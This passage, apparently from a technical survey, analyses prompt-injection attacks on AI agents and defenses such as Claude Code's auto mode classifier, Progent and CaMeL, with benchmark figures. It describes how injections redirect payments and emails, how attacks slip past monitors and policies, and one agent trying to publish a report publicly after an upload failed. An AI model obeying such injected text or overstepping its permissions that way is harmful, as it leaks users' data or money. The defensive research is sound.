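Opus 4.6 appeared fully resistant to attacks in coding but weak on the desktop, while Opus 4.8 did worst in the browser. Much of this pattern reflects changes in the attacks. Shade had stopped finding successful coding attacks, so Gray Swan trained a stronger version before the Opus 4.8 tests. Anthropic also replaced its browser attacks because the old ones almost never succeeded against Opus 4.8. The coding and browser figures therefore don't show whether Opus 4.6 was safer than its successors. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 faced the same attacks, and Opus 5 was far more resistant in all three settings.

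The gap between the success rate per attempt and the share of scenarios broken is largest in coding. Against Opus 5, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but an attacker with 200 attempts broke 13 of the 40 scenarios. In the browser, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, all in 11 of the 129 environments. That rate implies about 48 successes, or roughly 43% of the attempts in those 11 environments. An attacker who finds one of them needs only two or three tries on average.

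More capable models do not always resist attacks better. Of the browser attacks, 29.7% succeeded against Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, compared with 0.93% against the less capable Sonnet 5. This is some evidence against OpenAI's expectation that greater intelligence will eventually make models resistant to manipulation. Newer models can also be less resistant than older ones. On an older Gray Swan benchmark, an attacker with 100 attempts had a 6.0% chance of success against Opus 4.7 and a 9.6% chance against Opus 4.8. Anthropic considered Opus 4.8 the better compromise because it less often misidentified harmless content as an attack.

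For Opus 4.8, Anthropic and Gray Swan also held a week-long contest in which people attacked the model directly. They were still preparing one for Opus 5 when Anthropic published its July results. Those results therefore don't include people working against the current model, the kind of attacker that did best in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

### A stronger coding attacker

Gray Swan has since trained Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. In September, Anthropic reported how the old and new versions did on the same 40 coding scenarios. The figures below are shares of attempts, again with extended thinking. The last column shows results with a probe added, a detector that checks what the agent reads.

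| Model | Old attacker | New attacker | New attacker, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

With the probe on, the new attacker still succeeded within 200 attempts in every scenario against Opus 5, in 36 of 40 against Fable 5.1, and in 35 of 40 against Sonnet 5.

Some of the answers in this test didn't come from the model named in the table. Separate classifiers look for requests about hacking or dangerous biology and pass them to Opus 4.8, which is more vulnerable to prompt injection. Coding tasks often trigger this. In the test with the old attacker, Opus 4.8 produced 57% of the answers counted for Opus 5 and 95% of those counted for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 answered the other 369 requests, and none of those attacks succeeded. The safeguard against dangerous requests had increased the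 risk from prompt injection, and Anthropic is working to improve how the classifiers interact. The switch to Opus 4.8 probably also explains why Opus 5's attack success rate against the old attacker rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September.

But it can't explain the 90.93%. Even if Opus 4.8 also gave 57% of the answers in the test with the new attacker and obeyed every injection, Opus 5 must have obeyed about 79% of the injections in the remaining answers.

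Anthropic describes the new attacker as a stress test, not a model of realistic threats, because it practices on the same scenarios Anthropic then uses to measure it. But people often ask coding agents for predictable things, such as fixing a reported bug, so an attacker with a paid account can practice on realistic requests. The result also repeats what happened to Opus 4.5, which lost its perfect desktop score when Gray Swan improved the attacker.

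### How auto mode works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) explains that people who see many approval requests stop reading them. In March 2026, users were approving 93% of them. Users could avoid the requests by using a sandbox, which is safe but needs new settings for each added capability, or by turning off the permission checks, which is unsafe in most situations.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August, users were approving 97% of requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks turned off. Many users had also written rules that let Claude run any Python program without asking, which is almost the same as letting it run anything. Although the old system was nominally a fixed rule, its users had largely disabled it in practice.

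Auto mode replaces most permission requests with two detectors. The first, a probe, scans web pages, files and other tool results for injected instructions. Anthropic trains its probes on a model's internal representations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. If the probe finds something suspicious, the software adds a warning to what the model reads.

The second detector is a classifier that checks each action before it takes effect. It is meant to catch actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If it blocks one, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

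If a file tells Claude to upload the user's secret keys, the probe may warn the model, the model may ignore the instruction even without a warning, and if it obeys, the classifier may block the upload. All three defenses are probabilistic. The classifier sits where a reference monitor would, but it decides by judgment instead of applying a fixed policy. Anthropic has told it never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, but even that rule works only if the classifier recognizes what an action will do.

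The classifier also catches mistakes that have nothing to do with attackers. Once, when an upload to an internal drive at Anthropic failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, and auto mode stopped it. Christodorescu and colleagues claim this advantage for checks outside the model in general, and it also applies to a probabilistic check like this classifier.

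### Auto mode compared with human approval

To compare auto mode with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval request was for a clearly dangerous command. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands.

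The testers caught just six commands that auto mode allowed, so combining their reviews with auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, or slightly under 90%. They also became less careful during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers had little to lose, so people might do better on projects they care about. The 97% approval rate among real users doesn't show whether they do, because most of the commands they approve are harmless. The experiment also used plainly dangerous commands, not ones that an attacker had disguised to get past auto mode. Even so, it is good evidence that frequent approval requests are a weak defense.

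Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have been doing different kinds of work.

Auto mode doesn't seem to hinder developers much. On Team and Enterprise plans, developers who use it submit about 25% more code changes, although this may be because keen users adopted it first. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions contained at least one blocked action. It would be hard to persuade people to use fixed rules instead if those rules made an agent useless for complex work.

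### Auto mode against injections

The browser test is the best evidence that the detectors stop injections, because there they protected models that often failed on their own. Without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded, or about 406 of 1,290. Anthropic reports one success with auto mode. The attack success rate fell from 29.7% to zero for Mythos 5 and from 3.70% to zero for Opus 5.

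The Decoder's headline on these figures was that Opus 5 may have solved browser-based injection, although its article makes clear that the zero result depends on auto mode. If only the 129 environments count as independent trials, zero successful attacks is still compatible with a true success rate of about 2.3%. The attackers also developed their injections against Opus 4.7, so they had not adapted them to the combination of Opus 5 and auto mode.

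Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, trying each scenario ten times. The attacks had again been optimized against Opus 4.7. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

But attacks rarely succeeded against these models without auto mode either. With permission checks off and no other safeguards, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models. Because so few attacks would have succeeded anyway, the test is much better evidence for the models' training than for auto mode.

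Codex had more to gain from a second layer. With GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% when its automatic reviewer checked its actions. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these figures, so they may be out of date.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier more directly. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and showed Anthropic some that had worked. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo retested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

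The gain on unseen attacks suggests that Anthropic's changes generalize beyond the examples it worked from. But Apollo compared results on the same attacks before and after the change, so it had not designed them to beat the improved classifier. An attacker who studied the new version could presumably do better. On the other hand, Anthropic notes that Apollo's attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and that 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary use.

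Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat the probe and the classifier independently, because the probe checks incoming text and the classifier checks outgoing actions. But an attack could still get past both if its text and actions look ordinary.

### An attack without an injected instruction

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything, but noted that it had let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the injection results. He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which a software package's instructions include a step to run a helper program before the package's tests. The step looks routine, but the program steals the developer's data.

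Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, to run his code on a user's computer after the user had asked only for a summary of a web page. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that he tried three variants of the attack five times each, and that each worked three or four times. Fifteen runs are too few to give a precise rate, and Rehberger called the results representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive. Still, the runs show that auto mode can fail most of the time against a prepared attacker.

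Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, discussed the finding as a test of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. He added a correction three days later, after a reader on the programming forum Lobste.rs pointed out that the model never followed a malicious instruction from the website. Claude chose the steps itself, in an environment the attacker had arranged so that those steps would do harm. Willison now calls this a "confused environment attack". It still counts as prompt injection under a broader definition that includes any content that makes an agent act for an attacker.

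Developers train models to ignore planted instructions, and the tests described above measure how well the models do this. A model that resisted every attack in those tests could still be open to one that contains no instruction to ignore. A probe that searches for injected instructions may also miss such an attack. The remaining defense, the classifier, classified each step as harmless. In a few runs, Claude detected the intrusion and tried to stop the malicious program, but Willison reports that auto mode blocked the command that would have stopped it.

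An enforced limit applies no matter how the attacker got in. If the agent runs in a container without passwords or keys, and the network settings block unknown addresses, hostile code has little to steal and nowhere to send it. Rehberger and Willison recommend this setup for coding agents that run unattended.

Such limits can also have gaps. In January 2026, soon after Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, the security firm PromptArmor hid an injection in a document and made the agent send out a user's confidential files. VentureBeat reports that the attack worked on Opus 4.5 and that the agent sent the files through Anthropic's own web address, which the sandbox permitted. The leak would not have happened if the model had refused the injected instruction.

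### Anthropic's response and the wider rollout

Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed. The Next Web quotes his paraphrase of Anthropic's reply, which describes auto mode as "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee." Cat Wu of Anthropic had made a stronger claim at a conference in July. According to Willison, she said that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack."

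Anthropic was already more careful in the August announcement, writing that auto mode relies on classifiers and so does not eliminate risk. It recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. People missed most of the dangerous commands in one experiment, but they may review well when the software asks them rarely and about something they can understand as a whole. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests for single actions.

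On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. But the data in its August announcement cover only Claude Code. A coding agent can often work in a container on a copy of the code, with nothing valuable in reach. An assistant that answers a user's mail has to read and send mail, so a sandbox can restrict it much less, and more depends on the classifier.

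## Progent: a reference monitor for an agent's tool calls

A mail assistant needs its mail tool, but software can still control whom it writes to. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that checks each of an agent's tool calls against explicit rules before the call takes effect. The idea is more than 50 years old, and its developers also set requirements that Progent can be judged by.

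### The older ideas

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Some would write their own programs, and any of them might be hostile. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of an expert panel, recommended a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. The monitor must be tamperproof, run on every access, and be small enough to analyze and test completely.

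An agent that has read a stranger's email is like a program that a hostile user may have written. The agent's monitor therefore has to check every tool call and work the same way no matter what the agent reads.

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed eight design principles, which *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017) reproduces for a university course. Four of them apply directly to agents. Complete mediation means checking every access, so an agent's tenth email needs the same check as its first. Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its job requires. An assistant summarizing an inbox should be able to read mail but not forward it.

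Fail-safe defaults mean that the system refuses anything not explicitly permitted. If a developer forgets to permit a tool, the agent fails at its task and someone notices. If the developer instead lists forbidden tools and forgets one, everything seems to work until an attacker finds the gap. The principle doesn't help when someone permits the wrong thing, as Claude Code's developers did with `ping`. Economy of mechanism means keeping the checking code small and simple, because people have to find gaps by inspecting it. Ordinary use won't reveal them, since ordinary users don't try forbidden actions.

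Kenneth Biba's integrity rule, from MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), deals with how far a system can trust its information. Every program and every piece of data has an integrity level. In the strict version of the rule, a program may read only data at its own level or higher, and may change only data at its own level or lower. If a program s carries information from o₁ to o₂, then

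level(o₂) ≤ level(s) ≤ level(o₁).

The same holds for every further step, so information can never reach a higher level than the one it started from.

Under the strict rule, an assistant working at its user's level couldn't read a stranger's email. Biba's low-water-mark policy lets the assistant read the email but lowers its level to the stranger's, so it can no longer send mail in the user's name. The rule that David C relayed, which reduces a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text, has much the same effect. MITRE concedes that the low-water-mark policy has "rather disagreeable behavior" in practice. A program can lock itself out of data it needs to change, and the only remedy is to restart the program.

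### Checking a call

A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids a tool and may set conditions on its arguments, such as a maximum amount or a list of recipients. Progent applies the rules with ordinary code and no language model.

Suppose a user asks a banking assistant to review last month's transactions and then pay $900 in rent to account L-204. In simplified notation, the policy for this task could be:

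`allow get_transactions`

`allow send_money when recipient == "L-204" and amount <= 900`

The agent makes a call to retrieve the transactions, and Progent allows it. One transaction is a one-cent payment from a stranger, and its description contains an instruction for the assistant to send $500 to account X-731 first. The model follows the instruction and calls `send_money(recipient="X-731", amount=500)`.

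Progent takes the rules for `send_money`, puts any that forbid the call ahead of those that allow it, and fills in their conditions with the call's arguments. The amount is within the limit, but the recipient is wrong, so the rule allowing the payment doesn't apply. No other rule covers the call, so Progent blocks it by default. It returns a message giving the reason and reminding the agent of the user's task. The agent then calls `send_money(recipient="L-204", amount=900)`, which meets both conditions, and the rent is paid.

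Under this policy, the stranger can't get money to X-731 by rewording the description. A bank could also add a permanent rule by hand, such as one that forbids any transfer above $1,000. Progent applies permanent rules before task-specific ones, so a task's policy can't override them.

### Policies written by a model

Writing a new policy by hand for every request would be tedious, so Progent has a language model write them. Progent gives the model the user's request and the list of tools, but no outside data. This works well for the rent payment, because the request specifies the account.

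For other requests, the agent learns which tools it needs only as it works. In Shi and colleagues' main example, a user asks the agent to do whatever Alice asks in her email titled "TODOs for the week". The initial policy permits only a search for that email. Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent mail to be posted to the user's Slack, so the agent needs three more tools. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. The agent receives both Alice's request and the injected instruction as text returned by a tool.

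Progent therefore lets the model propose changes to the policy during the task. The model first decides whether a tool call could require a change, without seeing what the call returned. It reads the result and writes a new policy only if it decides that the call could.

Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, checks whether the new policy P′ allows any call that the old policy P does not. If there is no such call, A(P′) is a subset of A(P), and Progent adopts P′ automatically. This happens, for example, when the agent learns the user's Slack name and the model limits messages to that name. If the solver finds such a call, the change needs approval, even if it also removes other permissions. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can therefore only shrink or stay the same, whatever the model has read.

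The approver can be a person, or a setting that accepts or rejects every expansion. Developers can also set different rules for different tools.

### Progent's own results

With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones. Handwritten rules reduced that rate to zero.

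In these tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically. Shi and colleagues chose this setting to represent a careless user, which makes the 1.0% more impressive. But it also means the solver's check never stopped anything, so the 1.0% mainly measures how well GPT-4o writes policies. The initial policies alone reduced the rate to 2.5%. Rejecting every expansion gave a slightly lower rate than approving them all.

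No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion. However, the evaluation assumed that this reviewer had strong security awareness and would reject any malicious address. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests that ordinary users would do worse.

In addition to AgentDojo's fixed attacks, Shi and colleagues tried three attacks aimed at the policy writer. One added a request to permit the tools the attacker needed, and an automated attack program generated another. The attack success rate rose only slightly, even when every policy expansion was approved.

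### An independent adaptive test

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues repeated this kind of test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the policy writer. Their injection presented the malicious action as a necessary step the user had already authorized, so that the policy writer would permit it. They used the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo applications and ran everything three times. The table gives average attack success rates and the share of the user's tasks that the agent completed under the standard attack.

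| Application | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, Progent | Attack success, Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed, no defense | Tasks completed, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, which did worse on average than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suggest the adaptive attack's politer wording also made the agent less likely to obey. A low attack success rate may therefore reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defense.

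The adaptive attack roughly doubled the success rate in banking, where a successful attack can move money. The increase of 1.8 percentage points is larger than either standard deviation reported (0.7 and 1.3), though Narisetty and colleagues dismiss it as within one standard deviation. Three runs are too few to tell whether the attack had a real effect.

The test used one weak model and one handwritten attack. Nobody refined the attack step by step, as Nasr and colleagues did with theirs, or tried one that used only permitted calls. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds defenses of this type, and their results have not been peer reviewed. Anderson wrote that if a team of hired attackers fails to break in, the only conclusion is that nobody knows how secure the system is.

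In the office tasks, no attacks succeeded even without Progent, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it. Using Progent also took about 15 times as many model calls per task. A better model might write policies that block less legitimate work, since Shi and colleagues report little or no loss of usefulness with GPT-4o. But a company that wants to run a small, cheap model can't count on getting the same result.

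### Uptake

Security practitioners are recommending this design without waiting for stronger tests. In September 2026, Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* described guidance from Gee Rittenhouse and three specialists at Amazon Web Services, and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organization. They write that "the model is never the control" and call refusing tool calls by default the most critical architectural pattern for agent security. To apply it at scale, they suggest Cedar and Open Policy Agent, two existing systems for writing and enforcing access rules.

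This shows that the approach has moved beyond research papers, but not how many companies follow it. The guidance combines a fixed rule with a confidence score. High-impact actions always go to a person, while low-impact actions may run unattended if the score is high enough. If a model produces the score, part of the decision is again probabilistic.

### Judged by the 1972 requirements

Progent's checking code is hard to tamper with because it runs outside the model, so an injection can't change it unless the agent has a tool that can. The policy is more exposed because agents need it to be updated based on tool results. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in those results may cause an update to loosen the rules.

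Shi and colleagues can reply that the solver detects every loosening of the policy, so an attacker also has to get past the approver. Rejecting every loosening blocks this attack, but then the agent can't do what Alice's email asks. Asking the user to approve each one keeps the task possible but relies on the user to spot the attack. Only 6% of policy updates in the AgentDojo tests needed approval, which should help users stay attentive.

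How developers install Progent determines whether it checks every call. It can work as a proxy between an existing agent and its tools, with no changes to the agent's code, but the proxy misses tools built into the agent. Developers can cover those by adding a few lines to the agent. Anderson saw little chance of making a system secure by adding protection after it was built.

One computer in the 1972 report missed accesses in another way. Its hardware kept each user's program within its own memory, but most of the operating system, which programs needed for input and output, ran with that check suspended. An agent has a similar gap if its policy permits a tool that runs arbitrary code. Progent checks the call that starts the code, but not what the code does afterwards. Anderson thought existing machines could support a secure database if users could only submit queries and not write programs.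 For the same reason, Progent suits an assistant with a few narrow tools better than a coding agent, which also needs a sandbox.

The procedure that checks a call is small, at eight lines of pseudocode, although the real program also depends on a JSON library and a solver that are much larger. By comparison, the operating system that Anderson considered too big to verify had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

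Shi and colleagues claim that when a task's policy is combined with a general one, the result permits only calls that the general policy permits. This is not true of their own algorithm, which uses the task's policy whenever the general one has no matching rule. The algorithm does ensure that no task's policy can permit a call that the general policy forbids. The advantage of such a small mechanism is that a careful reader can find and fix this kind of error in a few minutes.

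A model that writes policies offers no such advantage. Its developers can't examine in advance every policy it will write, and a bad policy lets the attack through even when it is enforced perfectly. Narisetty and colleagues say that this makes it harder to meet the requirement for a monitor that people can verify. Progent's defenders can answer that the model writes the initial policy before it sees any hostile text, and that people can read the result and add permanent rules. People could instead write every rule by hand, but *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* calls that error-prone, despite Progent's tools for finding type errors and overlapping conditions.

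When a model writes the policy, the defense is again probabilistic. But an attacker who fools the agent still needs a harmful call that the policy allows.

### Harmful calls that the policy allows

In the rent example, an injection could tell the agent to pay the landlord twice. Progent's conditions apply only to the arguments of a single call, so they can't count earlier payments. The second transfer would go through unless the model had withdrawn the permission after the first.

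A more serious problem arises if the user asks the assistant to pay the bill in a file. The policy then has to allow transfers to whatever account is on the bill. An attacker who can change the bill can replace the account, and the transfer will look like a legitimate one.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent doesn't stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. For this reason, they left two of AgentDojo's attacks out of their tests. Both trick the agent into choosing the wrong hotel. Shi and colleagues argue that an attacker who controls the hotel information could falsify it, and that a person would be fooled too. This argument is fair for hotel reviews, but less so for bills, because a careful clerk would compare a new account number with the company's records. A rule could make the same check if someone maintained a list of approved accounts.

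Progent also does nothing about an injection that only changes what the agent tells its user, such as a false summary of a contract.

Trained models can help with all of these attacks, and Shi and colleagues present Progent as one layer among several. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 alone and 0.5% with Progent. Against a Meta-SecAlign model, the rate fell from 4.8% to 0.3%. Progent and the trained models mostly failed on different inputs in these fixed attacks, since Progent stopped about 93% of the attacks that had beaten each model, not much less than the 97% it stopped with GPT-4o.

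### Deciding what to trust

Progent trusts the user's request completely, because the initial policy comes from it. But Narisetty and colleagues cite Willison's warning that an attacker can trick a user into pasting in untrusted text. That text would then influence the policy before the agent made its first tool call.

Everything that tools return counts as potentially hostile, whether it comes from the user's own calendar or a stranger's email. Progent doesn't record which source an argument came from, so it can't apply Biba's rule. A monitor that applied it would need a trust label on every piece of data, and someone would have to assign those labels by deciding which email headers to believe, which parts of a shared document came from outside, and whether to trust another agent's output. Narisetty and colleagues found label assignment under-specified in every system they surveyed. MITRE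 had warned in 1977 that the strict rule protects information only if people assign the integrity levels properly.

Complete mediation requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, according to Levchenko's copy of the 1975 text. Even correct labels on the incoming data wouldn't provide this, because an agent's tool calls all come from the same model. A monitor that observes only what enters and leaves the tools can't determine whether the model took an account number from the user's request or adapted one from a stranger's email.

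The monitor could treat every call as untrusted once the agent has read anything untrusted, as the low-water-mark policy does. That would rule out requests such as "read this email and, if it's a meeting request, add it to my calendar", where the email has to influence the action. Developers usually handle such cases by asking the user to confirm, which brings back the problem of people approving without reading. Narisetty and colleagues say the deepest open problem in the field is which of these tasks can be secured. CaMeL makes part of that problem easier by changing how the agent works, so that ordinary software can track each value from its source to the tool call that uses it.

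## CaMeL: a guarantee built into the agent's design

CaMeL fixes an agent's whole program before the agent reads anything untrusted. It is the closest that agents have come to the parameterized query, which fixes a database command before a visitor's text arrives. Edoardo Debenedetti described CaMeL with colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

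### One request, step by step

An ordinary agent reads each tool's result before deciding what to do next, so untrusted text in a result can change the decision. CaMeL divides the work between two language models. The planner receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but never the tools' results, and writes a complete program in a restricted version of Python. The quarantined model extracts values, such as an email address, from untrusted text, but it can't call any tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.

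Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, goes through an example from the paper. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. In simplified form, the planner's program could be:

```
notes = find_meeting_notes()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", notes)
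title = ask_quarantined_model("Find the document Bob asked for", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

The planner writes `address` as a placeholder for a value it does not have, just as a programmer writes a question mark in a parameterized query. When the interpreter runs the program, it gives each value tags, called capabilities in the paper, that record the value's source and who may read it. The quarantined model extracted `address` from `notes`, so the interpreter records that `address` depends on `notes`.

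Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. Suppose the policy allows an attachment to go only to people who already have permission to read it. If Bob is on the document's list of permitted readers, the interpreter sends the email.

Suppose someone who can edit the notes adds a line telling any AI system to give `eve@example.net` as Bob's address, and the quarantined model obeys. The program stays the same, so the assistant still tries to send exactly one email with one attachment, but to Eve. The Dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023 and CaMeL builds on, had this flaw because it kept the attacker from choosing the agent's actions but not from choosing the address. CaMeL's interpreter finds that Eve isn't a permitted reader and blocks the email or asks the user.

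Bob's real address and Eve's both come from the notes, so the interpreter can't tell them apart by source. It stops the attack by checking the recipient against the list of permitted readers. If Bob is a new client whom nobody has added to the list, the interpreter also has to stop the legitimate email or ask about it.

### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, by Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), defines the guarantee precisely. Let u be the user's request, d the descriptions of the tools, and r everything that the tools and the quarantined model return while the program runs. The planner writes a program

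p = planner(u, d),

and the agent's tool calls are

calls = run(p, r).

An attacker who plants text in an email or a web page can influence r but not p. The attacker may therefore affect which of the program's existing branches the interpreter takes, but can't add a new one. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity. An agent is "CaMeL-secure" under a given policy if it has control-flow integrity and the interpreter enforces the policy on every tool call.

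The guarantee doesn't depend on how often the quarantined model resists an injection, so repeated attempts don't weaken it. It assumes that the request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, and that the interpreter works and tags the data correctly. As with Progent, a user who pastes a stranger's text into the request gives the attacker access to the planner.

Some attacks succeed even if all these assumptions hold. If the user asks for a summary of a contract, the quarantined model writes it, and an injection in the contract can make the model leave out an important clause. The program runs as written and no policy forbids showing a user a summary, so only the model's own resistance to the injection protects the user.

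Information can also leak through side channels, which are observable behaviors that depend on a secret. Suppose a program loads an image from an outside website once for every overdue invoice in a private file. The website's owner can count the requests to learn how many invoices are overdue, even though the program never sent that number. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers demonstrated side channels in their own system.

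Even a correct interpreter will enforce a bad policy. *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, the position paper by researchers mostly at Nvidia, criticizes CaMeL's payment rule for AgentDojo. The rule allows a transfer only if the recipient comes from the user and has permission to see all the payment details. It would block the payment if a user asked the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, because the account number comes from the email. But if a user asks the agent to pay Joe back for a bouquet and the agent looks up the price online, an injected web page could inflate the amount. The rule would allow that payment, because it restricts who receives the money but not where the amount comes from.

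The CaMeL paper concedes that users must write and maintain policies and may tire of approving exceptions. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's system for managing permissions. Claude Code users approved more than 90% of permission requests. If Bob's colleague approves Eve's address as readily, the document will go to Eve even though CaMeL is working as designed.

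### The cost, and a first adaptive test

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, a difference of about seven tasks. CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

Part of the difficulty is that the planner has to write code for results it can't see. To write code that picks the date out of a calendar entry, it needs the entry's format in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to every tool's description, as CaMeL's developers had done. A developer has to do this only once for each set of tools.

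The loss of usefulness varies a lot between models and tasks. On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for cooperating agents, running CaMeL on each agent reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, write better programs because they plan better, but they still lost an average of 13.4 points, more than the seven points lost on AgentDojo.

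Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of their adaptive attacks on twelve defenses, but *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) included it among ten defenses attacked on AgentDojo. In *AutoDojo*, a language model uses the injections tried so far and their scores to predict the type of defense and write a new injection. Six rounds of this process raised the attack success rate against the classifier PIGuard from 0% to 28.0% on GPT-4o mini. The success rate against Progent reached 7.7%.

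Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of the ten defenses overall. They argue that rewording an injection can't defeat a system that tracks where data comes from, as long as its policies are correct. But CaMeL reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models.

This is better evidence than CaMeL's results against AgentDojo's fixed attacks. However, the attacker didn't know which defense it faced and had far fewer attempts than the 800 Nasr and colleagues allowed. It also tried to make agents take unwanted actions, the kind of attack CaMeL prevents best. An attacker that knew about CaMeL would be more likely to try to falsify a summary or find a harmful payment that the policy permits.

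### When the plan meets a surprise

*Architecting Secure AI Agents* objects that a fixed plan fails when something unexpected happens, even without an attack. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to retrieve last week's sales from a billing service and plot them. The planner writes a call to the service's usual address, but the service has replaced that address with a new one. An ordinary agent would read the new documentation and change the call, but an agent with a fixed plan may repeat the failed call and never finish.

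Debugging is harder still. A user who asks an agent to fix failing tests can't know which files the agent will need, because each error message determines where to look next and each repair may cause a different error. The agent may also need new permissions along the way. For instance, if a service crashes only in production, the agent may have to read a log file that the user didn't mention.

The position paper argues that a planner cannot prepare for every surprise by writing a branch for each one, because nobody can list every possible error in advance. It adds that an attacker may be able to influence which branch the program takes.

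AgentDojo barely tests this problem. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). In most of the others, such as paying the bill in a named file, the agent can work out every step from the request.

Li and colleagues built AgentDyn to fill this gap. Its 60 tasks involve shopping, managing software projects on GitHub, and doing everyday chores. They take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's, and all require the agent to change its plan. Each task also contains at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a message on a checkout page telling the customer to log in first.

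Every defense in the table uses GPT-4o except Meta-SecAlign, which is a trained Llama model. DRIFT starts with a fixed plan but lets a language model approve some changes to it.

| Defense | Tasks completed without attacks | Success rate of a fixed attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 55.0% | 9.0% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.7% |
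| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

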